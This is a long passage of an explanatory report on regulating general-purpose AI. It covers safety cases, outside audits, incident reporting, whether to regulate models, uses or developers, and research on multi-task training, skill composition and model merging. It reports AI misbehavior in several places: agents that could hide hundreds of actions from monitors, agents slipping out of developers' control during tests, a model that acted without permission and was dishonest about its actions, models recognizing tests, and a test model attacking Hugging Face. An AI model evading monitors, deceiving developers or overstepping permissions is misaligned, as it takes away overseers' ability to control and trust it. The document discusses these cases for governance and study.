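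OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

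It is uncertain how well safety cases will work for general-purpose models. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) writes that safety engineers usually show that a system is safe for its intended use under particular conditions. This approach suits a railway signal better than a model that people can use for almost anything. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to advanced AI. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

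Courts may also impose conditions. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested its models without adequate security or monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint cites more than 80 cases, reported by OpenAI, in which the company lost control of agents during testing. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, and it seeks court orders and penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

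### Outside audit

Developers carry out most of these checks themselves, and they lose money if the result is bad. Shevlane and colleagues argue that internal testing is still essential because the staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. They also want outside researchers and independent auditors to take part, and in a mature system an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run before it could proceed. Under the EU's voluntary Code, signatories use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. California requires large developers only to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

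Companies have recently begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review in July and August 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can find flaws that a company's own staff miss. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

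Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR in October. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

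OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by AI companies. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, using training data and records of changes made during training. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. These two reviews come closest to an audit of a task mix of all the outside reviews under way, but neither is designed to test whether the combination of tasks caused a problem.

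Critics doubt that the four are independent enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI limits what the assessors can see and often chooses which staff they can speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can at least report the refusal. A deeper problem is that the companies choose their evaluators and set the terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

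### Release and incident reports

State law is more specific about release than about training. In California, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. In Europe, signatories of the Code normally send the AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market.

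Companies still largely decide for themselves whether to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU Act requires reports without undue delay, and signatories of the Code make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's definition of an incident may leave out some failures during training. It covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight, but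 only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever they learn something important about a released model, because users may discover new abilities or new ways to draw them out. By then the developer may only be able to limit the damage, especially if people have their own copies of the model.

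### What tests can miss

Tests give strong evidence when they reveal a dangerous capability but weaker evidence when they find nothing, because they may have been the wrong tests. Anthropic concedes that none of its tests of Mythos Preview's ability to act covertly reproduced the tasks it worried about, such as secretly copying the model out of the company. For most of these tests, Anthropic also did no extra training to bring out the model's full ability, so the scores may be too low.

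Combinations of capabilities make testing harder. The nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list can form 36 pairs and 502 groups of two or more, and each group could work in many settings. Testers have to choose which combinations to test, and they may overlook one for the same reason the developer did.

Because models can recognize tests, as Bengio and colleagues warn, it is also hard to judge whether attempts to improve the models' behavior have worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to consider rules against deception before acting. The rate at which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warns that models may be getting better at recognizing tests, in which case the figures could overstate the improvement.

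Supporters of testing combine it with other safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues would release a model gradually and gather evidence at each stage, and OpenAI adds isolated computers and constant monitoring in case a test or another safeguard fails. Anthropic's experience supports a gradual approach, because its tests missed Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior, which its staff then saw in early internal use. But the staff were already using the model for real work, and a more dangerous model could have done serious harm before anyone noticed.

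## The view that uses or developers should be regulated, not models

A test can show what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on who uses it, for what, and with which other tools. Several legal scholars and computer scientists therefore think the law should mainly regulate uses, the way companies manage risk, or the largest developers, rather than models.

A model that gains a dangerous ability nobody trained it for, before anyone has used it, is a hard case for all of these proposals. Something close to this happened with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access only to selected organizations.

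### A model without a purpose

Wang and colleagues expect a law for general-purpose models to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because a model's uses share only its technical properties, such as size and training compute, and the law has little else to rely on. These models have no common purpose, and their risks depend on the use. A lawyer who drafts a contract with one risks leaking a client's secrets, while a programmer risks adding a security flaw. Older AI systems each do one job, and those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or screen tenants all help someone make a decision about a person. They share risks such as discrimination, so one law can set standards for all of them.

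General-purpose models are also harder to test. To check a program that scores borrowers, an evaluator can run it on past cases that the developer held back from training and count the errors. The task determines what to measure and which inputs matter, and another evaluator can repeat the test. Evaluators of a general-purpose model usually measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The scores are weak evidence of how well the model will do a real job, especially after another company has fine-tuned it. Wang and colleagues therefore criticize SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, which would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. They think such an assessment may miss the source of the danger because it leaves out the people and organizations that will use the model.

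General-purpose models also raise legal questions that older systems rarely did. A model might reproduce a copyrighted song, falsely accuse a real person of a crime or help someone plan a biological weapon. Copyright, defamation and weapons control each have their own rules and experts, and Wang and colleagues doubt that one AI law could deal with them all.

The fourth difference concerns responsibility. The developer of a hiring program often works with the customer and knows what the program is for. With a general-purpose model, one company may fine-tune it and another may build it into a product. American product liability law makes the supplier of a component liable only in limited circumstances, such as when the component itself was defective. To apply this rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the product, but fine-tuning changes the model itself.

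Technical rules also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues point out that seed producers responded to the EU's law on genetically modified organisms by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky. Similarly, if a limit on multi-task training covered only joint training runs, a developer could train separate specialist models and distill them into one, as NVIDIA already does.

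Even so, Wang and colleagues would accept rules on models as a last resort, but only if rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They think catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon or loss of control over an advanced system, could justify rules on models.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024). A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or file, can look just like an ordinary work email. The harm is in the link or file, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. They therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, such as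 filters that scan incoming mail. They still want experts to try to misuse new models, but as an early warning of what criminals could soon do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that found an attack it couldn't prevent would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and its claims are weaker for accidents and reward hacking. It also makes exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. O'Keefe replied in May 2024, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, a view that the essay's exceptions support.

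If a model has learned to break into computers but nobody has used it to do so, a law on uses requires nothing of the developer. It could later punish someone who used the model to rob a bank. Outside testers of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor want might find the ability and warn the people who defend networks, but only if the developer gave them access in time. Wang and colleagues would also strengthen barriers along the "risk chain", the steps between a harmful intention and the harm. Someone who wants a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it, so governments can screen orders and license laboratories. A cyberattack has few physical steps, so these barriers would do less to stop a hacking model.

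Supporters of rules on models make the strong reply that a model can cause harm before it has any customers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of those models had never been released. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should consider the risk of losing control of such a model, not only the risk of misuse. Rules for users do little to prevent loss of control. Wang and colleagues accept much of this reply by making an exception for catastrophic harm, so they are closer to the supporters of testing than one would expect from their general argument.

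### Who carries the burden when developers are exempt

If the law regulates only uses, the companies that build products on a model have to make those products comply. The EU debated this approach while drafting the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems largely by their intended purpose, which suited hiring programs better than models with no fixed purpose. Later that year, the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU added a draft article on general-purpose systems. Under this article, a developer would not have come under the Act merely by making such a system available, but a company that put the system to a regulated use would have had to meet the requirements.

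Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reports an objection from ALLAI, a responsible AI organization. ALLAI warned that small businesses might find it impossible to make somebody else's model meet the rules for high-risk AI, and that they would be fully responsible for any damage, with no adequate way to seek redress.

The institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from technology, wanted the original developers to share the responsibility. They would have to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, check regularly for new risks and pass an outside assessment before selling the system. The institute argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could affect hundreds of products, and that the companies making those products could not know all the risks. It also noted that OpenAI's GPT-3, trained to process ordinary language, had unexpectedly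 learned to write simple computer programs.

In April 2023, more than 50 organizations and individuals signed a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, as Hendrix (2023) reported in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. They argued that companies cannot effectively remove a model's risks when they build it into an application, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not free the model's developer from responsibility. Mehtab Khan, a Yale researcher who worked on the brief, gave the example of a model that imitates musicians without paying them. To address that, a regulator would have to examine how the developer collected and licensed its data. A company that only builds an app on the model may know little about this.

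The opponents of an exemption largely won, since the final Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. But a downstream company can take on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. American legislators have also disagreed about whom to cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, while SB 1047 would also have applied to auditors and companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

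Wang and colleagues don't want to exempt developers either. They point out that only a few companies develop these models and control the core components and what is released. Regulating only uses is therefore a more extreme position than theirs, and the European dispute is an argument against that more extreme position.

### Making companies manage the risk

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Nobody can list everything people do with knives, so airports, hospitals and summer camps have different rules for them, and criminal law deals with stabbings. Coglianese and Crum think AI needs a similar mix of rules. Regulating AI is harder, though, because people can keep adapting a model after its developer has finished it.

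Supporters of this view reject fixed rules that tell a company exactly how to design or train its models, such as a limit on the number of tasks in a training run. To write such rules, a regulator would have to foresee problems that surprise even the developers, and the technology would keep changing. Engineers designed transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to handle language, and were surprised by how well the networks also handled images.

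A performance standard sets the result a company must achieve but not the method. Coglianese and Crum think this can work when a model has one well-defined job, such as taking orders in a restaurant. If the restaurant also lets the model answer questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill someone, and a standard for taking orders would not cover it. Regulators can set a standard only for a problem they have identified and can measure. If they instead require companies to publish test results, they still need good measures, and companies may learn to score well without reducing the danger.

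Liability does not require regulators to predict anything, because it makes a company pay after something has gone wrong. For the same reason, it is a poor way to prevent harm. Victims may also struggle to show which company caused the damage or that the company could have foreseen it, especially if the damage came from an ability that nobody had trained or predicted.

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which governments already use for other risks that vary widely and change quickly. This kind of regulation requires every company to manage its risks but lets the company decide how. A developer would have to investigate how people might use its model, and design and build it with those uses in mind. It would write a plan for finding and controlling risks, follow the plan, check the results, and record any changes to the model or its procedures. It would also need ways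 to warn users about known problems and hear from them about new ones. Government inspectors or outside auditors would check the plan and the company's work, and could do an emergency audit if they learned of a dangerous defect.

Unlike a law on uses, a law on developers would require the developer of the hacking model to have procedures for finding risks and to act on what it found, even if nobody was using the model yet. But the company would largely decide whether to stop training, add safeguards or restrict access. If nobody had thought to look for hacking skills, the company could follow its procedures perfectly and still miss them.

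Supporters of rules on models could reply that companies have an incentive to write plans that demand little of them. SB 53 has some of this problem, because it holds large developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI argues that transparency is not enough. Regular audits would go further, but an auditor would still need a standard for how much danger is too much. A ban on releasing models above a certain level of hacking ability would provide one, if evaluators could measure that ability reliably.

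### Duties for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want duties to depend on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending counts if it goes to research and development on models that learn from broad data and are meant to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The law therefore uses the breadth of models to help identify which companies to regulate, but does not restrict that breadth. The $1 billion figure is only an example. They estimate that five to ten American firms are developing systems at the frontier.

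Supporters of regulating developers compare them with banks. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole. AI developers likewise keep changing their models, and may use one faulty model to train or monitor others. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous because of something the maker does after selling them, so regulators can approve each drug separately.

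Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that rules on uses are less burdensome. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

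Their argument about training matters most for unintended abilities. A tendency to deceive may develop during training, and a customer who receives the model later is unlikely to detect it. A law that covered only models with known dangerous abilities would also be hard to apply during training, when it is least clear what a model can do. It would even discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. With a spending trigger, developers have the same duties whatever they find.

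For example, a developer might have to report regularly on its tests and precautions, and on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in models or systems that it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might have to disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious additional risk, such as using a new form of training. Neither duty would require anyone to decide whether the result counted as a new model.

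Company-wide rules can also cover dangers that arise from several models together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with some. The two could create serious risks that neither creates alone. This resembles Yang's fear about combining abilities, but it involves no joint training, so a limit on multi-task training would not prevent it. Separate tests of the two models could also miss it.

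This system could require the hacking model's developer to tell the authorities before anyone used the model, if the developer had spent enough to qualify and its tests had found the ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how much more to require, from nothing beyond disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. Disclosure could also come late. In their example, a company that made an unexpected discovery just after a regular report might not have to disclose it until the next one, unless it was about to make a major decision. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to report serious findings immediately.

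Lawmakers have begun to use company characteristics to decide which developers to regulate. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it defines those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large", according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, has no compute threshold. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

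A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They are less confident about dangerous models from developers that spend too little to qualify, and admit that they have no very good answer. If many people could build or obtain such models, governments might consider strict limits on possessing them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without close international coordination. For supporters of rules on models, this is the strongest objection to regulating developers instead, because duties on a few large companies do nothing about a dangerous model that someone else has built, copied or stolen.

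## Does training on many tasks give more than the separate tasks would?

The case for restricting breadth depends on whether joint training gives a model something that separate models would not have. Researchers usually test a weaker claim. They train one model on several tasks and a specialist on each task, then compare the joint model with each specialist on the specialist's own task. If the joint model does better, it has benefited from positive transfer, but it may have no new ability, since someone could send each question to the right specialist and get nearly the same results.

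The result also depends on how the researchers allocate training between the joint model and a model trained on a single task. If both see the same examples of that task, the joint model uses more data and computation in total, but if they use the same amount of computation, the joint model gets less training on each task.

### Gato against its own specialists

Reed and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks helped Gato learn a new one. They held back all data from four tasks and trained smaller versions of Gato on all the other data, only on data from the same family as the held-back task, or only on images and text. They then fine-tuned each version, and one with no earlier training, on a limited number of demonstrations of the held-back task.

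Training on all the data worked best for swinging up a pole on a cart and for an assembly task with a simulated robot arm. For an apple-collecting task in DM Lab, training on other DM Lab data was enough to get close to the top score. On the Atari game Boxing, the model with no earlier training seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest that Atari images differ too much from the rest of the data for earlier training to help.

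Reed and colleagues also trained a specialist with Gato's design and size on 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. Sharing the network with hundreds of other tasks seems to have made Gato much worse at Atari. They thought a larger model might do better, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent for robots, games and computer screens. Its developers say it outperforms or closely matches specialist systems.

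### When two kinds of data help each other

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, looked for a rule that predicts when two kinds of data will help each other. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and descriptions of molecules. For a pair of data types i and j, they fitted a formula of this form:

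L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The left side is the loss of a joint model with N parameters, trained half on each type of data. The first term on the right is the average loss of two separate models of the same size. C is the most that training on both types together can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the loss added by sharing one model, which shrinks as N and the total amount of data (D) grow. The joint model does better than the separate models when C is larger than the sum of the last two terms. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where they are equal the competition barrier.

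Suppose C is 0.10 and the two penalties are 0.12 and 0.08. The penalties add up to 0.20, so the joint model's loss is 0.10 higher than the average loss of the separate models. If α and β are both 0.3, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would halve both penalties. Their sum would then be 0.10, which would put the model at the barrier.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The largest crossed the barrier as predicted, doing better than two networks of the same size trained separately on speech and text. In smaller models, speech and text had visibly competed. During one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the model stopped improving at speech for roughly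 15,000 training steps.

This prediction succeeded, but only for one pair of data types, and it was about loss rather than any particular ability. The formula also assumes part of its conclusion. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the barrier exists because the formula treats the benefit as a constant, C. If C is positive, the harm must eventually fall below it, so the two data types will always help each other at a large enough scale. A single C also cannot show that speech helps text more than text helps speech. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) fits a separate coefficient for each direction.

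### Reinforcement learning across several subjects

In reinforcement learning, help between tasks often goes only one way. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 problems from each of six subjects: maths, coding, science, logic, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each subject alone and on all 18,000 problems together.

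Maths, coding and science scores rose even when the model was trained on other subjects. Scores in the other three subjects improved much only when the model was trained on them directly. Training on other subjects raised scores least on the hardest tests. Training on a mixture of all six subjects worked about as well as training on the target subject alone, and sometimes better. The mixture included the same 3,000 problems in the target subject, plus 15,000 from the other five.

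Cheng and colleagues think pre-training had already exposed the model to a lot of maths, code and science, so training on almost any subject could bring that knowledge out. If they are right, some of the apparent surplus from joint training is ability the model already had. They found support for this when they gave their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger mixture, many attempts at each problem. On a maths competition, the untrained model caught up with it at 64 attempts per problem. But on a type of logic puzzle, the trained model could solve problems that the untrained model seemed unable to solve.

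This partly reassures people who fear entirely new abilities. But it also means that training on harmless subjects could bring out a dangerous skill that the model learned in pre-training but had not used.

Some combinations of training tasks lower performance far more than the separate tasks do. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, coding and logic puzzles, separately and together. Before training, it scored 67.5% on coding. Training on maths alone lowered this to 64.2%, and training on puzzles alone raised it to 71.4%. Training on maths and puzzles together lowered it to 44.9%, although adding the two separate effects would have predicted about 68%.

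When Li and colleagues added coding problems to the training mix, the model's coding performance no longer collapsed and it reached its best overall average, 56.6%. But it scored 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone.

It is hard to tell how much of a fall like this reflects lost ability. When Li and colleagues changed the standard wording around the questions, a puzzle-trained model's score on one coding test fell from 51.8% to 3.0%, although its parameters had not changed. A model may still be able to write a program but no longer present it in the form needed for scoring.

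*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer between subjects could be very lopsided in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on logic puzzles raised its maths score by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points it gained from training on maths. Training on maths raised its logic score by only 9 points, compared with 77 from training on logic. The order of training mattered too. A model that learned maths and then science scored 41% on science, compared with 25% for the reverse order.

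Training on maths, science and logic together gave higher scores than separate training in logic (95% against 88%) and science (40% against 38%), but a lower score in maths (80% against 83%). The logic gain may not be real, because a logic-only model reached 98% in the training records, perhaps under different test conditions. Developers can use such differences to choose what to train on. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that selects subjects partly by how much they help with others.

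### Joint training compared with combining specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) more directly addresses whether one model can do more than a team of specialists. Its researchers trained five specialists from the same 4-billion-parameter model, one each in maths, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. They also trained a single model on all five subjects at once, and combined the specialists either by distilling them into one student or by merging their parameters. The scores below are percentages, and the last row averages all nine tests.

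| Test | Specialist in that subject | Joint training | Specialists distilled | Parameters merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2024) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| Tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.0 |

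The model trained on all five subjects beat the single-subject specialists by one point on average, even though it had 1,000 training steps to cover all five and each specialist had 400 for its one subject. When the researchers gave both methods a similar amount of computation, joint training led by about four points, so it is an efficient way to train a model.

There is much less evidence that training on many tasks produces something a team of specialists could not. The maths specialist did better than the science specialist on both science tests. If each test went to the specialist that scored highest on it, the team would average 60.8%, only 0.4 points behind the joint model. Combining the finished specialists also worked about as well as joint training.

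Practice in any of the other four subjects left the tool-use score at about 50%, where it had started. The tool specialist reached 59.1%, and the joint model 60.7%. The other subjects seem to have helped only once the model was also practicing with tools. The difference is small, but developers could easily miss an effect of this kind if they tested each part of the training separately.

Joint training also made the model worse at checking its own work. The researchers asked each model to read its own working and judge whether the answer was right. The shared starting model scored 83.3 and the merged model 82.3, but the joint model only 58.1. Anyone who relied on the joint model to check itself would have lost a useful safeguard without seeing any drop in the ordinary scores.

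*To Mix or To Merge* also claims that joint training creates emergent abilities, because the joint model learned to solve somewhat different problems than the specialists did. This is weak evidence, since two models trained on the same subject from different random starts would also solve somewhat different problems. The nine tests also mostly examine one subject at a time, whereas Yang's essay on crossbreeding is about what happens when abilities work together.

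### How many combinations there are

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue mathematically that language models learn skill combinations they have never seen. Arora and Goyal picture a network with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other. A line joins a skill to a text if a reader needs that skill to understand the text. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about texts joined to that skill. Its competence at a set of four skills is the same share for texts that need all four.

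The number of sets grows very quickly. A thousand skills can form

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion

different sets of four. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text and divides it into passages of 1,000 tokens. That makes 10 billion passages. If each one uses four skills, they can cover at most about a quarter of the sets. A model that does well on most sets must therefore be able to handle combinations that were not in its training text.

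However, a passage might use more than four skills. One that uses ten contains 210 sets of four, so 10 billion such passages could in principle cover all 41 billion sets. The argument is stronger with the tens of thousands of skills that Arora and Goyal have in mind. Ten thousand skills form about 416 trillion sets of four, and 10 billion ten-skill passages could cover at most 0.5% of them.

Counting shows only that most combinations are missing from the training text. Arora and Goyal argue that models learn them anyway. They start from the observation that a language model's loss falls predictably as its size and data grow. They assume that texts draw on random sets of skills, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions closely follow the part of its loss that better prediction could remove. They derive that competence at sets of skills improves almost as fast as competence at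 single skills. But real writers don't choose skills at random. Many texts combine grammar with irony, and very few combine virology with logistics, so the result may not hold for the rare combinations that matter most for safety.

Skill-Mix tests the same idea in practice. The tester picks several skills at random from a list and asks the model for a text that uses them all. A request might call for a metaphor, a logical fallacy and an appeal to sympathy in the same few sentences. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and calculated that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that a broadly trained model can produce new combinations, although writing a paragraph with five features is much easier than carrying out a long technical project.

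### Why combined abilities can appear suddenly

Suppose a task needs k skills and the model applies each one correctly with probability p. If the skills succeed or fail independently, the model completes the task with probability pᵏ. With four skills, that is about 6% when p = 0.5 and about 66% when p = 0.9. Success at the whole task becomes more than ten times as likely, although each skill becomes less than twice as reliable. Someone who tested only the whole task could think that a new ability had suddenly appeared.

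*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports this pattern in diffusion models, a type of image generator, trained on an artificial task. The models first memorized their training examples, then learned to produce combinations less and less like them. The chance of getting an entire image right was the product of the chances of getting each skill right, so the ability to make new combinations appeared suddenly. The paper suggests that the same process may partly explain sudden gains in larger models. Predicting such a jump depends on having measured the separate skills.

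The formula pᵏ will underestimate a model's success rate if the model tends to fail at several skills on the same problems, and overestimate it if combining the skills is itself difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that practiced pairs of maths skills separately through reinforcement learning and often scored above 69% on each. If the skills were independent, these models would solve at least about 48% (0.69 × 0.69) of problems that needed both. In almost all cases, the models failed to combine the two skills.

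### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills, provided that it already has them. In the title, f and g are two such skills, and f(g(x)) means doing g and then applying f to the result.

*Select and Improve* (2026) adds another condition, based on chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When a model's earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning made it much better at chains of three to five parts. When the fine-tuning had included only separate problems, reinforcement learning on the long chains brought no improvement, although the model could do every step. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may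 differ because the models had different amounts of earlier practice at combining steps.

Training on pairs of problems can help a model solve longer chains, though. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the model needed the answer to one to solve the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% for a model trained on the original single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

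How well a model combines familiar steps also depends on how they are arranged. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could reuse familiar steps in arrangements they had not seen in training. They learned balanced calculations such as (7 − 5) × (3 + 2) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable at calculations such as 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)), where the nesting is all on the right.

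Developers have good reason to train models on multi-step tasks. An assistant that books a trip has to search, compare and pay, and each step depends on the last. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It recommends giving priority to multi-step tasks. For the risk of unplanned combinations, multi-step training matters more than the number of subjects in the training data. A model that has practiced long office tasks may have learned a general way of linking steps, which it could also use for a cyberattack.

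### Merging finished models

Model merging is the closest thing in AI to crossbreeding. A developer calculates the parameters of a new model from those of two or more trained models with the same structure, without further training.

The simplest method is to average each parameter. Suppose a parameter is 1.0 in the original model, 1.4 in a version fine-tuned for maths and 0.9 in a version fine-tuned for Japanese. The average of the two versions is 1.15. Another method, task arithmetic, adds the changes from each fine-tuning to the original value. Here the changes are +0.4 and −0.1, so the merged value is 1.3 if both are added at full weight. A third method, TIES, drops small changes and, where the remaining ones differ in sign, keeps only those whose sign has the larger total. Here it would discard the −0.1 and keep the +0.4, giving 1.4.

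How well merging works depends on the method and on which models are merged. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the merged model's average score was 53.7% with plain averaging and 61.0% with TIES, the method used for the last column of the table. Merging the tool specialist with the coding specialist raised the tool-use score from 59.1% to 62.3%, while merging it with the science specialist slightly lowered that score.

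*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) adds selection to model merging. The researchers started with one Japanese language model and two English-language maths models. A search program tried 1,000 recipes for mixing their parameters and kept the one that did best on a set of training problems. In a second method, the program left the parameters unchanged and searched for a good route through the layers of two models, so a question might pass through some layers of one and then some of the other. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

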